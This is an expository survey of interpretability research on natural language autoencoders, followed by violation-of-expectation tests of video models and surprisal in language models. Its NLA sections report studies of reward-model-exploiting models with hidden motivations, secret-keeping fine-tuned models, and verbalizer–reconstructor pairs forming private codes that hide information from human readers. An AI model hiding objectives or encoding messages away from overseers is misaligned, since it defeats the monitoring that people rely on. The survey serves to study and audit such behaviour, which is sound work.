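An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer writes a description of one activation. The researchers ask for the description with a fixed prompt, in which the activation takes the place of one token. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers. It uses the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned conversion.

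If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. To make results comparable across models, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

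If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means they are perfect.

Training has two stages:

1. Warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be considering there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. FVE reached about 0.3 to 0.4.
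2. Reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from them. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, and corrects the reconstructor towards the true activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

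The error formula doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions fluent, so fluency isn't evidence that a description is correct.

The method can still suggest ideas that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later confirmed this independently of the NLA by finding such examples in the training data.

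NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Hidden codes, false claims and edited descriptions

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions before reconstruction, and found little evidence of such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE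 much more, but this also removed information that any reader would have used.

However, the verbalizer made many false claims about the text. The researchers measured this by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The warm start may be partly responsible, since its instructions called for specific examples from the text. A verbalizer that has learned this style may supply details whether or not the activation contains them.

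The verbalizer's claims about themes were true more often than its claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it correctly identified the subject but named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA output for repeated themes. This rule comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It may not hold for claims about what the model intends, where false claims could recur as often as true ones.

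To find out whether a description reflects something the model uses, they returned to the couplet about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ.
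3. They added Δ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled by a strength α, and let the model write the second line:

new h = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

In one case, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked roughly half the time. At high enough strengths the model stopped writing "rabbit" altogether, but some of its lines became incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained on a different layer.

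The partial success is good evidence that the description picked out something that influenced the rhyme. But Δ came from text containing the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment reduces this worry. The model saw a formula that rewarded even numbers, was asked for an odd number, and usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Random changes to the activation had less effect. The result is fragile, because it depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

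### From good reconstruction to true description

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but also warns that explanations can be wrong. The technical paper states the first point more carefully and never claims that accurate reconstruction guarantees a true explanation. Because training rewards reconstruction, the reliability of the explanations depends heavily on how well reconstruction accuracy tracks truth.

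Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score can't show that a description explains an activation correctly, because identifying a state is different from explaining it. They compare the description to a witness who can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a lineup without knowing what he did on the night of the crime. In their example, one part of a description names apologetic words that trigger the activation, and another part claims that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right region of numbers. If so, the score would stay the same if the second part were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

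They argue that their objection still stands even though editing the words about the rhyme and the reward changed what the model did. The new words made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and the experiment then showed what that activation did. The evidence came from the intervention, and the reconstruction score would have been the same for any wording that produced the same activation. They also point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice, to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, is hardest to follow where NLAs are most wanted, because nobody has an independent record of whether a model privately suspects a test or hides an objective.

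This argument about what the score can prove is sound, but it does not show how often descriptions mislead. If a model represents "softening bad news" differently from "estimating social class", the wrong claim could move the reconstruction away from the target and lose some reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak effect of this kind for claims about the text. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld note that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, which suggests that the reconstructor responded to closeness of meaning.

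Two audits of released NLAs for small open models measured the problem. The first, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations and checked which activation was closest to the real one. When the competitors described other conversations, the correct description came closest in all 320 comparisons. When the competitor was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original came closer only 60.2% of the time. This average over 35 conversations has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is not clearly better than the 50% expected from chance.

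The test favored the reconstructor, which had trained with the verbalizer, and the comparison used the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original claims were true. NLAs make many false claims, and when the original claim is false, there is no reason to expect it to score better than another false one. The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. The result still shows that a near-perfect ability to match descriptions to conversations is weak evidence that the details are true.

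In the second audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2% with the most lenient threshold and 1.6% with the strictest).

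The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, a separate comparison also suggests that many of the details were not in the activation, since probes recovered the general meaning of the text about three times as accurately as specific facts. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. The NLA seems to convey the gist of a passage and fill in the details.

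A claim can also be grounded but false. Dingeto built a small artificial setting in which every fact about the text was known, and trained NLAs from scratch. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, using false statements that the reconstructor relied on. He exposed the codes by substituting a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of code claims that were grounded then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Denamganaï and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran paraphrase tests on full-sized NLAs and found no such codes. These results are compatible with Dingeto's, because codes can form but don't seem to have formed in the released systems so far.

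Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised its score, but the separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The score rose because the verbalizer restructured its sentences. Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During its own training, the target receives a penalty when small linear probes fail to read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time.

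On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero. An independent probe was more useful, scoring a randomly chosen true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. But someone has to choose the facts before training, so the method can't check claims about an objective nobody anticipated. It is also less clear what the written description adds when a probe is available for the chosen facts.

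### Whether descriptions convey more than the input text

A true description of an activation can be useless for understanding the model. If the activation contains most of the text the model has read, a verbalizer could recover that text and comment on it, as any reader could. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been trained to explain activations. The other is the question-answering method that activation oracles extend.

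Li and colleagues used a common benchmark with questions such as which currency belongs to a country mentioned in the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained question-answerer was right 64% of the time, as was the same model given the plain text and no activations. Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations. Answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as the trained question-answerer on most of the questions. Success on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that the verbalizers do more than reread the text, though these results don't prove that rereading is all they do.

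In a harder test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, then asked a verbalizer that had not seen the biographies about each person's country, favourite food and other details. When the facts matched stereotypes about the names, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and to 0% when the facts were wholly invented, so the verbalizer had apparently been guessing from the names.

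They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the facts. A faithful verbalizer should then have had nothing to report, but it gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. The rest suggest that the verbalizer was presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

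The same confusion affects a striking result for NLAs. Anthropic repeated the auditing game with a model trained to exploit errors in its reward model. Auditing agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% without the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA's weights already contained knowledge of the planted behaviour, because it started as a copy of the altered model. The NLA helped the auditors, but its verbalizer may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation.

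Tests on fine-tuned copies avoid this problem, because a verbalizer trained on the original model can't have learned the copy's secret. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles passed such tests, and they recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in the prompt. Broader training may explain why they succeeded where Li and colleagues' verbalizers failed. For NLAs, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". Descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. A sceptic could object that the verbalizer inferred the word from the hints.

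Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide an answer. They ran the original model and its secret-keeping copy on the same input and subtracted one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned copy) − h(original)

Subtracting one activation from another should largely cancel anything that comes only from the text they share. The verbalizer had never been trained on differences, so a preliminary test checked whether it could describe the results of arithmetic on activations. The test combined activations on the pattern king − man + woman, which should give "queen". Descriptions of the combined activation named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

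When the verbalizer described the differences between the two models, it named the secret word for most of the copies. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the text contained no hints. This is the best evidence that NLA descriptions can convey something absent from the text. But as with other planted behaviours, narrow fine-tuning may have made the secret easier to read.

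Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that had not been planted. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. It did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text, for nearly all of 32 ways of asking each question. The model had evidently registered clues that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader could find the same clues without the activations. This comparison would be harder for a model stronger than any available reader.

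### Longer training and rewards for true claims

If reconstruction were a good substitute for usefulness, an NLA that reconstructs better should help auditors more. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B, using several tests with known answers. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores went different ways:

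| Test | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a secret word the model hides | Mostly kept improving |
| Report a concept added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
| Tell whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Little or no improvement |
| Judge a blogger's age group | Little or no improvement |
| Judge the period of a book | Declined |
| Mention a method the model could have used on a maths problem | Declined |

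They suggest that scores decline for information that contributes little to reconstruction. The verbalizer has limited space, and training may replace a remark about the model's method with a quotation from the text that helps the reconstructor more. This is a mild form of the problem that Hsia and colleagues demonstrated for deletion scores, since nobody set out to cheat. Even so, optimising reconstruction as a substitute measure for long enough reduced some of the information that auditors wanted.

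The hint test, which comes closest to explaining behaviour, showed a different pattern. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If it chose the wrong answer, the researchers ran it again without the misleading square to check whether the square had caused the choice. A judge had to determine from the NLA's description whether it had. None of the changes to the training method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing connect this result with the CHIVE experiments, in which NLAs also failed to improve predictions about edited prompts, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

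They did improve most of the other scores by giving the verbalizer more input. The original method reads one layer at one token, while theirs reads 28 layers and a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer. The extra layers matter because the verbalizer sometimes detected a secret word more reliably in early layers than in the layer it was trained on.

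To reduce false claims, the researchers also had a language model check each description against the text during the last 50 rounds of training. The verbalizer gained reward for true claims and lost it for false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the verbalizer became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

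The judge could reward only claims it could check against the text. A verbalizer trained this way might learn to be careful about names and dates but remain as unreliable as before about the model's intentions. A reader who found no errors in the checkable claims would then be less likely to doubt the others. Šekrst and Geld propose keeping the two kinds of claim in separate fields and marking statements about a state's purpose as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The reconstructor makes such tests easier to set up. An auditor can edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

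## Surprise at impossible events in video models

Written descriptions of a model's activations can be false, and checking them takes further experiments. Developmental psychologists have a related problem with infants, who cannot describe what they expect. They show infants two scenes that are alike except for one impossible event, and measure how long the infants look at each. Researchers now run a version of this test, called violation of expectation, on models that predict video.

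### The method in infant research

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months usually don't search for an object they have watched someone hide. He concluded that they cannot represent an object they can't see. But searching also takes motor skills, so infants might know about the hidden object and still fail the test. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe a 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and two colleagues that only required infants to look:

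1. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest.
2. The researchers put a box in the screen's path. As the screen rose, it hid the box.
3. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there.

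The infants looked longer at the impossible event. The researchers inferred that the infants remembered the hidden box and expected the screen to stop against it. Infants rarely make a surprised face, and in this field "surprise" means only that the infant detected a mismatch with what it expected.

The infants might instead have looked longer because they were still taking in the full swing, which they had just watched many times. So the researchers repeated the test with the box out of the screen's path. The same full swing was now possible, and the infants no longer looked at it longer. Margoni and colleagues call this a no-expectation control because it keeps the feature that might attract attention and removes the violation.

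A second kind of control tests whether a simpler expectation explains the result. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave both items to one of two puppets than when she gave one to each. They may have expected her to share fairly, or just expected similar characters to have similar amounts. When she lifted covers to reveal items that were already there, the infants looked equally long at both arrangements, which counts against the simpler explanation.

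Researchers can also change the situation so that a different outcome should be surprising. When a monkey puppet had two items to hand out to another monkey and a giraffe, 19-month-olds looked longer if the giraffe got anything. When the monkey had three items, enough for all three puppets, the infants looked longer if the other two puppets got unequal shares. A fixed preference for one arrangement would not explain both results.

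An infant's failure to look longer at an impossible event is hard to interpret. In one study, four-and-a-half-month-old girls reacted when an object rolled through an obstacle, but boys of the same age did not. Depth perception matures later in boys, so they could not tell whether the obstacle was in the way. With a clearer layout, both sexes reacted at two and a half months. Occasionally, infants even look longer at the expected event. Baillargeon saw this in pilot work when a noticeable melody accompanied the events.

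The method also reveals mistaken expectations. Infants of two and a half months expect a screen to hide anything behind it, so they are surprised when an object appears in a low window in the screen. The method shows only whether infants have an expectation. If they look twice as long at one violation as at another, that does not mean the expectation behind it is twice as strong.

Critics object that someone can always think of another low-level explanation for longer looking. Margoni and colleagues reply that many of these explanations are far-fetched, and they openly favour the richer interpretation. They are not neutral, since Baillargeon, one of the coauthors, helped invent the method, but they accept that a positive result without controls proves little.

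### Prediction error as surprise

A video model receives some frames and predicts what comes next. Some models predict pixels. Others predict a representation, the list of numbers that the model's encoder will compute from the coming frames. Researchers calculate the surprise at each moment t as

surprise(t) = ‖predicted(t) − observed(t)‖₁

The bars with the small 1 mean that we take the absolute difference between each pair of numbers and add them up. To score a pair of videos, researchers usually average the surprise over each video and subtract:

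score = average surprise (impossible) − average surprise (possible)

A positive score counts as a correct answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

In an invented example, a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops. In the possible video the ball is there, and in the impossible one it has vanished. Suppose the model predicts (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) for the moment when the screen drops. The possible video gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.6), so the surprise is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The impossible video gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the surprise is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Over the whole video, the values might be:

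| Moment | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ball enters the picture | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ball is behind the screen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Screen drops | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Afterwards | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the model gets this pair right. The ball's entrance also causes a high error, because it can't be predicted from the earlier frames, but this happens in both videos, so the subtraction removes it. We could not interpret the 0.50 without the matched video, because a possible video of a busy street might average 0.55.

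*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind such scores, that if a model's predictions capture real physics, its surprise should be lower for possible videos than for impossible ones. Researchers need to infer the reverse, that a model with this difference in surprise has captured real physics. That inference works only if they can rule out other causes of the difference, as in studies of infants.

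### ADEPT, a model with objects built in

An early machine version of the test comes from Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*. Their model, ADEPT, converts each frame into a list of objects with rough shapes, positions and speeds. It keeps many guesses about the scene at once, including objects that are out of sight, and a physics engine like those in video games moves each guess forward. Surprise is

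surprise(t) = −log p(frame t | earlier frames)

Surprise, measured as the negative natural logarithm of probability, is 0.7 for an observation the model gave a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one it gave a probability of 0.001. A model that followed only ordinary physics would give a vanishing object a probability of almost zero and lose track of the scene. Smith and colleagues therefore allowed a small chance at every moment of an object appearing, disappearing or changing speed for no reason.

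The researchers built eight scenarios from infant experiments, including the rotating screen, and matched each violation with one to three controls. ADEPT rated the impossible video as more surprising in 79% of comparisons on average, compared with 47% to 63% for three neural networks without built-in objects. It was the only model to do better than chance in all eight scenarios. The researchers also asked 60 people to rate how surprising 64 of the videos were. In six scenarios, ADEPT distinguished impossible from possible videos about as well as people did.

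ADEPT's failures show why a missing reaction is ambiguous in machines too. In one video, the screen rotated through an object, but ADEPT misjudged the angle and inferred that the object was still underneath. It therefore showed no surprise, even though its physics engine contained the right rule.

### V-JEPA, a model that learned from ordinary video

Meta's V-JEPA has no built-in object representations or physics engine. It learns by predicting the representations of large hidden blocks in ordinary videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, from three collections it had not seen in training. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys and 66% from GRASP, both computer-generated, and in 62% from InfLevel, which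 uses filmed scenes.

These figures need a better baseline than 50%, because the two videos in a pair may differ in ways unrelated to physics. Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on 20 untrained networks with random weights. If an untrained network scores above 50%, some visual difference probably reveals which video is impossible. The table compares a smaller version of V-JEPA with these networks.

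| Property | Collection | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Moving objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

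V-JEPA did not significantly beat the untrained networks on three of GRASP's properties: that objects keep their colour, that they cannot pass through one another, and that a collision sets an object moving. On InfLevel, it failed on gravity and solidity. These failures may have more to do with memory than physics, because the scenes depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

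Garrido and colleagues relabelled these videos as if every container were ordinary, so that no memory was needed. V-JEPA's scores went up, but so did those of the untrained networks. The relabelled pairs were no longer properly matched, so the improvement is weak evidence of understanding.

The researchers also tried giving the model different numbers of frames before it predicted the rest, and reported the best result for each property. This favors the model, because picking the best number requires the answers to the test. The results can show that the model has the information it needs, but not how well it would do on a property for which the number of frames hadn't been tuned. The researchers point out that infants, by contrast, aren't told which property an experiment is about.

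They did the same for every model, including the untrained ones, and found that V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly with one fixed length. The IntPhys result is the most reliable. There, they avoided choosing a length by taking the lowest surprise across all lengths, and the main V-JEPA model misjudged fewer than 0.3% of pairs on the private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property. GRASP scores varied most with length, even for untrained networks, so the 66% on GRASP deserves more caution.

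V-JEPA's accuracy on the private test set also depended heavily on comparing matched pairs. For hidden objects, its average surprise ranked only 0.28% of matched pairs wrongly, but the error rate rose to 38.3% when the possible and impossible videos were not matched. Using the most surprising moment of each video instead of the average reduced the error on unmatched videos to 19.2%, compared with 24% for people. The maximum is more likely to pick out the violation because the average includes everything that makes a video hard to predict.

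Smith and colleagues had argued for explicit representations of objects, but Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without them. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. But training repeated those hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this is not a close parallel to a baby's first week. The conclusion about intuitive physics also depends on whether success on IntPhys is enough to show it.

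### IntPhys 2

Several of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos with shadows, textured backgrounds and often a moving camera. The videos test whether models expect objects to continue to exist, keep their form, move continuously and block one another.

Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle, and the ball either carries straight on or changes direction. Changing direction is possible only with the obstacle, and carrying straight on is possible only without it. A model that is just worse at predicting changes of direction will get the pair without the obstacle right and the pair with it wrong. Using both pairs serves the same purpose as moving the box out of the screen's path.

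| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The first four models predict video, and Gemini answers in text. The main-set scores are slightly inflated because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran each model only once on the held-out set. People judged one video at a time, which is harder than comparing a matched pair. The predictive models stayed near chance in both versions.

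Near-perfect scores on IntPhys therefore did not carry over to more realistic scenes, though V-JEPA may still have learned some physics. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests, and Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models' short memory partly explains the results. A model that has lost the frames showing the ball has no basis for predicting that it will reappear. Some scores were higher, such as V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuous movement with a moving camera, but the subsets are small enough for some high scores to occur by chance. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well the newest systems perform.

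### Measuring surprise at the place and time of the violation

An average over a whole video can be positive for the wrong reason. If the ball vanishes on the left but the prediction error rises on the right, the model still gets the pair "right". Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested for this by marking where and when each violation becomes visible:

1. Find the first frame in which the object looks different in the two videos. This is the start of the violation.
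2. In each later frame, mark the area where the object's outline differs between the videos.
3. Find the patches of the picture that overlap this area. V-JEPA divides video into small squares that each last two frames, so it has a separate prediction error for each patch.
4. Subtract the possible video's error from the impossible video's, using only the marked patches. Compare this local score with the global score from the whole picture.

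They applied both scores to 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts collection. The model was an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Global score wrong | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one pair, the local score was 0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169, so averaging hid the model's correct response to the violation. In another, the local score was −0.0318 and the global score was 0.0007, so the model passed only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

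The 28.7% comes from a model that did no better than chance, so it is not a typical rate for good models. In the table, this model was right on 44% of pairs globally and 47% locally, and its scores may often have been positive or negative by chance. Agreement between the scores isn't a sign of understanding, since it was about 89% before training, fell to about 59%, and returned to about 89% by the end, when the model's accuracy was still close to 50%.

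The more useful results come from models that did well on the global score. A V-JEPA trained on a different set of children's recordings scored about 80% on continuous movement globally but only 54% locally. A much larger V-JEPA trained on internet videos scored about 68% globally and 73% locally. A researcher who had only the global scores would have ranked the first model higher.

Local scores can still mislead. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a higher error for the possible video than for the impossible one where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest, but did not test, that this happened because the possible video contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not. An empty background may be easier to predict than a moving ball, even when the ball should be there. Scoring only the marked area excludes errors from the rest of the video, but the two videos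 by definition look different in that area, so their errors could differ because of appearance, even if the model has no expectation about physics.

### Motion, colour and repeated frames

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that repeating a single frame so that nothing moved could raise the prediction error above that of the original clip, although a motionless scene breaks no physical law. Changing the colour throughout a clip could lower the error. In simulated scenes, some impossible events had a lower error than possible ones, and a fixed error threshold for detecting impossible events wrongly flagged many possible ones.

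Hristov and colleagues also tested models that predict the result of an action. Giving these models the wrong action raised their prediction error, as it should if they have learned what actions do, but changing the scene's appearance also had a substantial effect on the error. They conclude that a model can represent physical information without its prediction error being a reliable measure of physical surprise. A low score on a surprise test therefore does not show that the model lacks the information, since a probe trained on its activations might still find it.

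One remedy is to include a visual change as a separate condition. *LeWorldModel* (2026) does this in three simulated environments, using some clips in which an object suddenly changes colour and others in which objects jump to a random place. The model's surprise was consistently higher for the jumps than for undisturbed clips. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the model reacted to the broken physics or to the sudden change in the picture. The colour clips help separate the two because they also contain a sudden change but leave the object's path intact.

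Even this control depends on what counts as physics. *LeWorldModel* treats a sudden change of colour as merely visual, while GRASP treats it as a violation, because real objects don't change colour by themselves. A model that reacted to colour changes would fail the first test and pass the second. The same ambiguity arose with the infants, who might have expected either fair sharing or equal possessions. Researchers therefore need to specify which expectation they are testing before they choose controls.

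With good controls, a positive result supports a fairly specific claim, such as that the model's predictions depend on an object that is no longer visible, but not a claim about its understanding of physics in general. V-JEPA's results for gravity and solidity show that success on one property doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Models that only answer in text

Many models accept video but produce only text. They don't predict the next frames, so researchers can't measure prediction error and have to question the models instead. Garrido and colleagues showed such models both videos in a pair, told them that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which one. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks.

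This test differs from V-JEPA's, in which the model receives no instructions and the researchers make the comparison. A text model has to understand the question, compare the videos and answer in the requested format, and it can fail at any of these steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave replies such as "both videos are plausible" in 10% to 15% of cases, and the researchers counted these as errors. A text model can also answer correctly without expecting anything while the video played, for instance by applying a rule it learned from reading.

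Bordes and colleagues found that the models' performance depended heavily on the wording and format of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to answer "yes" or "no" than 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL could not follow the 1-or-0 instruction at all. Most models did worse when they received more frames. The Gemini models accepted whole videos but sampled only one frame per second, so the researchers had to lengthen the videos to keep the models from missing the event. A wrong answer might therefore result from the prompt or the sampling rather than from a poor grasp of physics.

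With open models, researchers can examine the output probabilities as well as the written answer. Garrido and colleagues compared the probabilities Qwen2-VL gave to "1" and "2" when asked which of two videos was impossible. The model named a video each time, but the two probabilities were often nearly equal, meaning it had barely favoured one video over the other.

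## What a language model expected: word probabilities and matched situations

Reading Qwen2-VL's probabilities still required the model to understand a question. With text, researchers can leave out the question and record the probability a language model gives each word in a passage, given the words before it.

### Surprisal and minimal pairs

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

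surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. Each bit halves the probability, starting from 1, so a word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

A single value says little, for the same reason that a single video's prediction error does. Six bits might be high for the last word of a proverb and low for a surname. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one targeted way. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used pairs of both these kinds:

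- Grammar: "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".
- Everyday events: "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".

The sentences in the second pair are identical up to the last word, so only that word's probability can differ. Suppose a model gives "arrow" a probability of 1/8 (3 bits) and "interview" a probability of 1/4,096 (12 bits). The 9-bit difference means the model gave "arrow" 512 times the probability of "interview". In the grammar pair, the change comes earlier and may also affect the probability of "studied", so researchers compare the probabilities of the whole sentences. They repeat this for hundreds of pairs and report how often the model gave the right sentence the higher probability.

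### Frequency, length and message

A model may prefer one word just because it is more common. Suppose "arrow" has a surprisal of 16 bits without context, and "interview", a more common word, has 14. In the invented example above, the words about the archer lowered the surprisal of "arrow" by 13 bits and that of "interview" by only 2, so the context accounts for the preference. We can also test the same two words in a sentence that should reverse the preference, such as "The magazine published the". A model that always favoured "arrow" would get this pair wrong.

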